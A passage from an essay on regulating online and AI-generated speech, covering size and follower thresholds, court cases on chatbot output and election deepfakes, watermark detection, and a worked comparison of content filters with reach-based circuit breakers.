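In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the federal appeals court for Maryland upheld an order that kept the state from enforcing these requirements against the newspapers. Judge Wilkinson found the law content-based because it singled out political messages. It also compelled newspapers to publish information and gave the state a role in supervising them. He noted that disclosure rules usually apply to the campaigns that pay for a message, while Maryland had put the burden on the sites that carried it. A site can easily avoid that burden by refusing political advertisements, as Google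 had already done in the state.

The law was also poorly targeted. Russian agents had relied heavily on unpaid posts, which the law did not cover, and the state had no evidence that they had bought advertisements on newspapers' websites. The law therefore failed even the less demanding test that courts use for election disclosure rules, so Wilkinson did not have to choose between that test and strict scrutiny.

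The size threshold did not cause the defeat of Maryland's law, and the decision does not rule out similar duties for Facebook. But a higher threshold would have left out most of the newspapers that sued, and the state's evidence about foreign interference concerned the large platforms. The state's case was weakest for the small sites that only a low threshold would cover.

### Problems with regulating by size

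Legislators often use size as a stand-in for market power or the ability to afford compliance. In *Regulating Internet Services by Size* (2021), the law professor Eric Goldman and Jess Miers examine the problems with this. A count of users does not reliably identify companies with either trait, and legislators may fail to define what they are counting and over what period. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, is on the same EU list as Google, although it relies largely on donations.

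Goldman and Miers also worry about how platforms behave near the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has 44.9 million users in the EU, earns €2 a year from each, and would have to spend €10 million a year on top-tier duties. Adding 200,000 users would put it over the threshold, bringing in €400,000 and costing €10 million. The platform makes more money by not growing unless it expects to add at least 5 million users, so the threshold caps growth for some companies. The Louisiana tax on large newspapers had the same effect.

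Legislators can phase the duties in as user counts rise, so that a platform with 46 million users pays for only a little more supervision than one with 44 million. They can average the count over a year or longer, which protects a small service that becomes popular for a month. They can also combine measures, as Spain does for influencers by counting both followers and income. Each addition makes the law fit its purpose better but also adds a definition that companies can dispute.

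Size can still be a useful trigger despite these problems. Applying every duty to every website would put small ones out of business. A volunteer who runs a forum, for example, cannot pay for an independent audit. Exempting small services protects speech, provided that the duties on large ones are not a pretext for targeting particular opinions.

### Counting people's followers and views

Several governments apply the same method to individuals, counting either the speaker's followers or the views of a single post.

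| Country and year | What officials count | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2013 | 5,000 views or 500 shares of one post | Defamation becomes a crime, with up to three years in prison |
| Russia, 2014 | More than 3,000 readers a day | Bloggers must register and follow rules for the mass media |
| Egypt, 2018 | 5,000 followers | The media regulator can block the account for false news |
| Ethiopia, 2020 | More than 5,000 followers | The maximum sentence for disinformation rises from one year to three |
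| Russia, 2024 | More than 10,000 followers | Owners must identify themselves to the state |
| Spain, 2024 | 1 million followers on one service or 2 million in total, plus €300,000 in income and 24 videos a year | Influencers must register, label advertising and protect minors |
| Italy, 2025 | 500,000 followers or 1 million views a month | Influencers must follow broadcasting rules on advertising, minors and hate speech |

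China's highest court and chief prosecutors created its rule by interpreting the existing crime of defamation. The law already required "serious circumstances" before a false and damaging statement became a crime, and the interpretation made the number of views or shares one way to prove them. A week after it took effect, police in Gansu province detained a 16-year-old boy who had posted questions about how they had handled a man's death. His post had more than 500 shares. The police released him within days, after a public outcry.

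In April 2014 a Beijing court sentenced Qin Zhihui, a blogger, to three years in prison for defamation and "picking quarrels". One of his posts, shared more than 10,000 times, falsely claimed that the government had paid enormous compensation to a foreign victim of a train crash. The rule has also protected private people. In 2021 a Hangzhou court gave two men suspended sentences for inventing a story that a local woman was having an affair with a delivery driver.

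The *Daily Telegraph* reported in 2014 that activity on Weibo, China's main public social network, had fallen by as much as 70 percent, based on an analysis it commissioned of 1.6 million users. The government was also arresting well-known commentators at the time, and many people were moving to the more private WeChat, so it is unknown how much of the fall the 5,000-view rule caused.

Speakers have little control over how many people see their posts. Under the Chinese rule, an opponent can share a post hundreds of times, or pay for software that views it, and so help make its author criminally liable. Cheap AI-run accounts would make this easier, and could also push a critic past Ethiopia's 5,000-follower threshold.

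In response to Russia's 2014 law, the blogging service LiveJournal stopped displaying exact follower counts above 2,500, and the search company Yandex closed its ranking of popular blogs. Russia dropped the register in 2017 but introduced a similar one in 2024. If owners of channels with more than 10,000 followers do not register, they may not sell advertising or collect donations, and other people may not repost what they publish. The repost ban directly limits the reach of people who prefer to remain anonymous.

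Ethiopia used its new law within days. In March 2020 police arrested Yayesew Shimelis, a journalist who had reported online that the government had ordered 200,000 graves in preparation for COVID-19. The government denied the report, and prosecutors charged him with spreading disinformation. The effects of the follower rule are harder to isolate in Egypt because prosecutors can use other laws. In 2020 a Cairo court sentenced two women with large TikTok followings to prison under a law against violating "family values", which applies regardless of follower count.

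### What makes a follower rule abusive

A low follower threshold causes some of the harm, because 5,000 followers is few enough to include local reporters and neighbourhood activists, while very few people have a million. But if Ethiopia raised its threshold to a million, the government could still jail its best-known critics, probably the ones it most wants to silence, for longer than its obscure ones. If Spain lowered its follower threshold to 5,000 and kept the rest of its decree, many small businesses would face some annoying paperwork.

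Chinese, Egyptian and Ethiopian officials use audience size to decide how severely to treat a statement that the state considers false. In effect, these are content rules that become harsher as the audience grows. There is a serious argument for them, since a lie that reaches more people can do more harm. But the government that enforces the rules also decides what is false, sometimes about its own conduct, as with the graves in Ethiopia. A true report that embarrasses officials also does them more harm as it spreads.

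A registration requirement can be more harmful than it looks. Russia's 2014 law and Spain's 2024 decree both require people with large audiences to register and to follow rules written for the media. The Russian law made bloggers check the accuracy of what they published and give up their anonymity to an agency that could block their websites. Spanish influencers' duties mainly concern advertising and children. The decree applies only to people who make at least €300,000 a year from their online activity, so it doesn't cover a campaigner with 5 million followers who earns nothing from them.

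Italy's rules are harder to classify. They cover anyone with enough followers or views, and the duty not to incite hatred requires the regulator to judge content. But broadcasters have the same duty, and influencers can challenge fines before judges the government does not control. The *Washington Post* could also go before independent judges in Maryland, as could Amazon in Luxembourg, although Amazon lost. The boy in Gansu had to depend on strangers protesting online, and under the new rule a critical post with 500 shares could put its author at risk too.

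## Content rules and reach rules for AI-generated content compared

In an American court, the schoolboy in Gansu could have argued that his post was protected speech. Even a deliberate lie has some constitutional protection in the United States, which makes content rules hard to defend there. If AI-generated text and images had no such protection, a legislature could restrict their content at much less legal risk and would have less reason to adopt reach rules.

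### Whether AI output is protected speech

A lawsuit that seeks to hold a company liable for what its chatbot told a user works as a content rule. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued in Florida after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds. She refused in 2025, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Drawing on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, she looked for a human being who had made an expressive choice and did not find one behind the chatbot's answers. The case later settled without a final ruling.

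In a later case, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged Minnesota's May 2026 ban on AI "nudification" tools, which can turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude. Legislators passed the ban by 197 votes to one, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Each violation can cost a company $500,000. xAI sued five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricts speech because of its content. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge declined to block the ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed. That reason did not depend on whether a generated image is speech.

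Some scholars want courts to settle the question by looking for a human contribution. A second Knight First Amendment Institute essay, on autonomous AI agents, borrows a test from copyright law. The US Copyright Office asks how much a person contributed to the creative result and how well they could have predicted it. The Supreme Court decided that a photographer was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had chosen the pose, the costume and the draperies. Someone who only tells a machine what a picture should look like has not contributed enough to be its author.

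The essay applies this test to four speakers. A journalist who uses AI to tighten her own article keeps full protection. An artist who chooses among hundreds of generated images has protection only for the selection and arrangement. A campaign worker who tells a swarm of AI agents to write and post thousands of attack messages has none. A website that publishes hundreds of AI articles a day with hardly any human review would have to show that its reviewers made real editorial choices. In borderline cases, people could use drafts or records of their prompts to show that they contributed.

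Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment protects AI output even without a human choice behind each output, for two independent reasons. First, readers have a right to receive information whatever its source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made an American ask the post office in writing to deliver a Chinese communist magazine. Second, an AI company makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and builds its guardrails. When Google's image generator produced Asian Vikings in 2024, people blamed Google, and Google changed it. Barthold argues that the company doesn't need to foresee every output, just as Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land.

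The Knight essay answers the argument about readers by noting that the right to receive information developed in cases with human speakers. One court refused to recognise a right to hear captive monkeys, even if the monkeys were willing to communicate.

This answer is not enough. If a state forbade chatbots to criticise its governor, the law might escape First Amendment review under the human-contribution test, because nobody wrote any particular criticism, unless the company could show that it had trained the chatbot to express such views. But the law would be objectionable mainly because of what it kept from readers, whom Barthold's first argument protects. His position also has a drawback, because he thinks that most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors, would face strict scrutiny and fail.

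The dispute matters less for posts on social media. The TikTok user who posts the kowtow video thought of the scene and chose to publish the result, so a law that removes it restricts human speech on either theory, at least in part. Yiyang Mei's *The Disintegration of Free Speech* reviews the established exceptions to protection, such as obscenity and fighting words (insults likely to provoke violence), and finds that none comfortably covers AI-generated pornography or political misinformation.

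The human-contribution test would mainly make it easier to regulate the content of chatbot answers and of posts by swarms of agents, which a limit on each item's audience misses. Like a reach rule, the test relies partly on something a court can measure without judging the message. It presumes that output is unprotected if a system produces it too fast, or in too large a volume, for any human to oversee.

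### Finding the AI-generated posts

A reach rule that pauses only AI-generated posts needs a way to recognise them, and legislators do not agree on what counts as AI-generated. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 bills and laws, most of them American, from 2022 to the start of 2025 in *AI Watermarking*. Six of the bills did not define AI. One measure covered any content that "includes any synthetic media", while another covered only media that a reasonable person would mistake for a real recording.

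The choice between these definitions largely determines whether a reach rule stays content-neutral. The broad definition applies regardless of the message, but it would pause a holiday video with AI-generated subtitles along with the kowtow video. The narrow one would spare the holiday video, but somebody would have to decide what viewers would believe. In 2025 a federal judge in California cited a similar definition as one reason an election law was content-based.

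The EU has tried to draw finer distinctions. Its AI Act requires many of those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. A draft code of practice from March 2026 proposed one icon for content that AI generated entirely from prompts and another for human-made content that AI partly changed. Small edits such as colour correction may need no label. Sekwenz (2026) points out in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* that these boundaries remain unclear. The disclosure duty does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who makes the kowtow video as a hobby might not have to label it, and a pause that relied on the labels would miss it.

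The AI Act also requires AI companies to mark their output in a way that software can detect. For text, this usually means a watermark. A language model writes by choosing each word, or part of a word, from several likely ones. In one common method, the company uses a secret key to mark half of the possible words as favoured at each step and makes the model more likely to choose them. Anyone with the key can then detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

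Short texts are hard to check in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nudge raises the share of favoured words from 50 to 60 percent. A 1,000-word human article would contain about 500 favoured words, and would almost never reach the 600 typical of a watermarked article by chance. A 25-word post would typically contain 12 or 13 if human and 15 if watermarked, but about one in five human posts would contain at least 15 by chance. Any limit that caught most watermarked posts would also pause many human ones.

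In August 2026 Anthropic explained how it watermarks text from its chatbot Claude. Mike Masnick argues on Techdirt that such marks will burden people who use AI properly most. A reach rule would increase that burden. If platforms paused every marked post, honest creators would lose viewers by leaving the mark in, and deceivers would have another reason to remove it or to use a downloaded model that doesn't add one. Fábrega and colleagues conclude that no method of tracking or detecting AI content is a "silver bullet". They also cite a report that OpenAI held back a watermark for ChatGPT in 2024 partly because it might have reduced use.

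Mistakes affect real recordings as well. Sekwenz cites a study of COVID-19 warning labels on TikTok, in which 37.3 percent of the videos examined had a label although their information was harmless, and 7.7 percent were harmful but had no label. A detector for AI images can also make both kinds of mistake. If it wrongly flagged a witness's footage of a police killing as fake, the pause would delay the kind of video that critics of circuit breakers most want to protect. A politician caught on camera could also claim that a real video is AI-generated and ask for a pause.

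The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report their moderation decisions to a public database, and Sekwenz examined some 153 million reports about content that platforms had classified as synthetic media. About 85 percent recorded a removal, 12 percent a demotion and fewer than 1 percent a label. The reports do not show that the platforms acted because the content was synthetic, and they may leave out many labels. Still, the figures suggest that when platforms restrict synthetic content, they usually remove it, which is harsher than the pause that supporters of reach rules have in mind.

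### What happened to the election-deepfake laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advert in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it without the label. Governor Gavin Newsom of California denounced the video and in September signed two laws against election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

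One of the laws, AB 2839, allowed anyone who received "materially deceptive" election content to sue the person who distributed it. The term meant audio or video digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. The law applied to fakes of candidates that were reasonably likely to damage their reputation or their chances, and to fakes of election officials or voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. Satirists could publish such content only with a label.

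In *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, for example, voters had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote. But whether the law applied depended on the content's topic and whether it was true. The law also favoured one side, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that helped one. A fake video of Trump kowtowing to Xi could lead to a lawsuit, but a fake video of him rescuing a drowning child could not.

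The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, and Mendez thought California had less restrictive options. It could have banned only false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who had suffered harm to sue. It could also have relied on fact-checking and replies, including Community Notes on X. The state's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up, but this did not persuade Mendez.

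The expert had a point, because the median AI video on X had been online for more than 11 hours when it received its first note. A short pause on fast-growing posts would give the corrections that Mendez prefers more time to appear, which is probably the best argument for a reach rule in elections. Under *Playboy*, a pause on election fakes alone would face the same test as AB 2839, so the pause would have to cover other fast-growing posts too.

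Mendez also objected that the label for satire would have filled the whole screen in many videos and would "kill the joke". He found the law too vague as well. The same fake video might help a candidate with some voters and hurt her with others, and when he asked whether the Harris parody broke the law, the state's lawyer took no position. His order protects only the three plaintiffs (Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and a lawyer, Kelly Chang Rickert), but other defendants could cite its reasoning.

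The companion law, AB 2655, would have made large online platforms take down deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). It had a reach trigger, since it applied only to large platforms, but its duty concerned content. Mendez struck it down under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, without deciding whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) covers X and the video platform Rumble. In a *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California agreed not to enforce the law against any other platform unless an appeals court sets the judgment aside.

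California appealed to the Ninth Circuit. X's lawyers at Cahill replied in March 2026 that AB 2655 interferes with the editorial decisions that Section 230 protects (Cahill, 2026). The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute lists the case as open.

The Section 230 ruling matters for reach rules too. If a state ordered platforms to pause every post at a million views, they could argue that deciding how long to keep showing a post is also an editorial decision protected by the federal statute. Nobody has tested that argument against a rule that ignores content. Congress could avoid the problem by amending Section 230.

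Minnesota's law is older and harsher. Since 2023 it has been a crime there to share realistic deepfakes of candidates without their consent to influence an election. The law applies to people who act knowingly or with reckless disregard, during set periods before the vote. In 2024 the legislature extended it to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and barred candidates convicted under it from holding office. The law has no exception for parody (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Ellison*, 2024).

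Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it. She found that it did not cover Kohls's videos, because he labels them as parody. Franson could sue because she had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy, but she had voted for the law in 2023 and had waited too long to challenge it. The same day, the judge excluded an expert's statement that free speech could not counteract deepfakes, because the statement cited an article that ChatGPT had invented. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in February 2026, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026).

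X filed its own suit against Minnesota in 2025. That December a judge denied X an early victory because the company had not shown that the law could harm it (Law360, *X Corp. v. Ellison*). X amended its complaint, and the attorney general asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

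The Minnesota law therefore remains in force, and these cases have not settled whether it is constitutional. Someone who posts an unlabelled parody in Minnesota risks prosecution under a law that a court might well strike down, and nobody can count the people who decided not to post because of that risk. In California, the court at least explained what a narrower version of the state's law might look like.

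A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota's ban on nudification, a form of sexual deepfake, was probably easier to defend than California's election laws, because those laws affected political speech. Unlike a limit on views, the ban also applies when someone makes an image, before anyone else has seen it.

### A filter and a circuit breaker compared

An invented example illustrates the drawbacks of each approach. Suppose users upload 1,000,000 AI-generated posts to a platform, and 10,000 of them are unlawful. Under a content rule, the platform runs a filter that removes 90 percent of the unlawful posts at upload and mistakenly removes 2 percent of the lawful ones. Under a reach rule, a circuit breaker pauses every post at 100,000 views. Only 500 posts reach that threshold, including 50 unlawful ones. Without any rule, those 500 posts would average 1,000,000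 views each, and the others would average 3,000.

Without either rule, the 50 popular unlawful posts would get 50 million views and the other 9,950 about 30 million. The filter prevents 90 percent of these 80 million views, or about 72 million. The breaker allows each popular post its first 100,000 views and stops the remaining 900,000, which prevents 45 million views of unlawful posts.

The 990,000 lawful posts would get about 3.4 billion views. The filter loses 2 percent of those views, about 68 million. The breaker delays 900,000 views for each of 450 lawful posts, 405 million in total.

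| | Filter | Circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful posts affected | 9,000 removed | 50 paused |
| Unlawful views prevented | About 72 million | 45 million, if the paused posts never resume |
| Lawful posts affected | 19,800 removed | 450 paused |
| Lawful views affected | About 68 million lost | 405 million delayed |

The filter looks much worse than the breaker by number of posts affected. It removes 44 times as many lawful posts as the breaker pauses, and more than two-thirds of the posts it removes are lawful. Most of the people who posted them have small audiences and are unlikely to get anyone's attention when they complain. However, the breaker affects about six times as many views as the filter.

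The comparison also depends on how many delayed views never happen. The breaker loses almost no lawful views if everyone who would have watched a football clip today watches it tomorrow instead, but it loses as many as the filter does if 17 percent of the delayed views never happen.

The figure of 45 million depends on somebody checking the 50 unlawful posts during the pause and removing them. If the pause ends after 24 hours without any checking, those posts resume along with the others, and their viewers are as likely to come back as the viewers of the football clip. If 17 percent of delayed views never happen, as before, the breaker would prevent fewer than 8 million views of unlawful posts and lose about 69 million views of lawful ones. Nine out of ten paused posts are lawful, so a pause that ignores content always loses nine lawful views for every unlawful view it prevents.

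Checking 500 posts is a small job compared with filtering a million. Suppose the reviewers are only as accurate as the filter, so they remove 45 of the 50 unlawful posts and 9 of the 450 lawful ones. This prevents 40.5 million unlawful views and 8.1 million lawful ones, a ratio of five to one, compared with about one to one for the filter. Lawful posts that pass the check are still delayed, though the delay can be much shorter than a day if the reviewers work quickly.

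This combination does best on these numbers, but it is not a pure reach rule, because the number of views only determines which posts get checked, and the platform then removes posts based on their content. A platform could adopt it voluntarily. If a legislature required it, courts would treat the removals like any other content rule, so the law would have to define unlawful posts narrowly enough for courts to uphold it.

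The filter's assumed accuracy is also generous for political content. Software can recognise copies of a known illegal image fairly reliably, but California's own lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody was unlawful. If a filter for election deepfakes caught 60 percent of the unlawful posts and wrongly removed 5 percent of the lawful ones, it would prevent about 48 million unlawful views, only slightly more than the breaker would with perfect checking. It would also prevent about 171 million lawful views.

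Views are the wrong measure of harm from sexual deepfakes, because each post has its own victim. The filter removes 9,000 of the 10,000 posts before anyone sees them. The breaker stops only 50, each after 100,000 people have seen it. Fraud falls between these cases, because the damage grows with every viewer but scammers can keep each version of an advert below the breaker's limit. A filter that recognised the scam would still remove most versions.

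### Private conversations

None of these figures includes chatbots. If a chatbot gives millions of users the wrong election date, the breaker does nothing, because each answer has only one reader and would reach them even under a limit of one view.

A filter could work in private conversations, but it would have to check every one. With 100 million conversations a week and the same 2 percent error rate, it would block lawful answers in about 2 million of them, including some about illness or how to vote. A narrow rule against false statements about voting dates and places, like the one Mendez suggested for California, would lead to fewer mistakes because officials publish the correct dates and places.

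The legal status of AI output therefore matters most for chatbots, where limiting the audience cannot help. If Judge Conway's doubts prevail, a state could order a company to block false answers about elections, or accurate ones that embarrass the governor, without passing strict scrutiny. If Barthold's view prevails, both orders would have to pass strict scrutiny, and the order against false election answers would have a much better chance.
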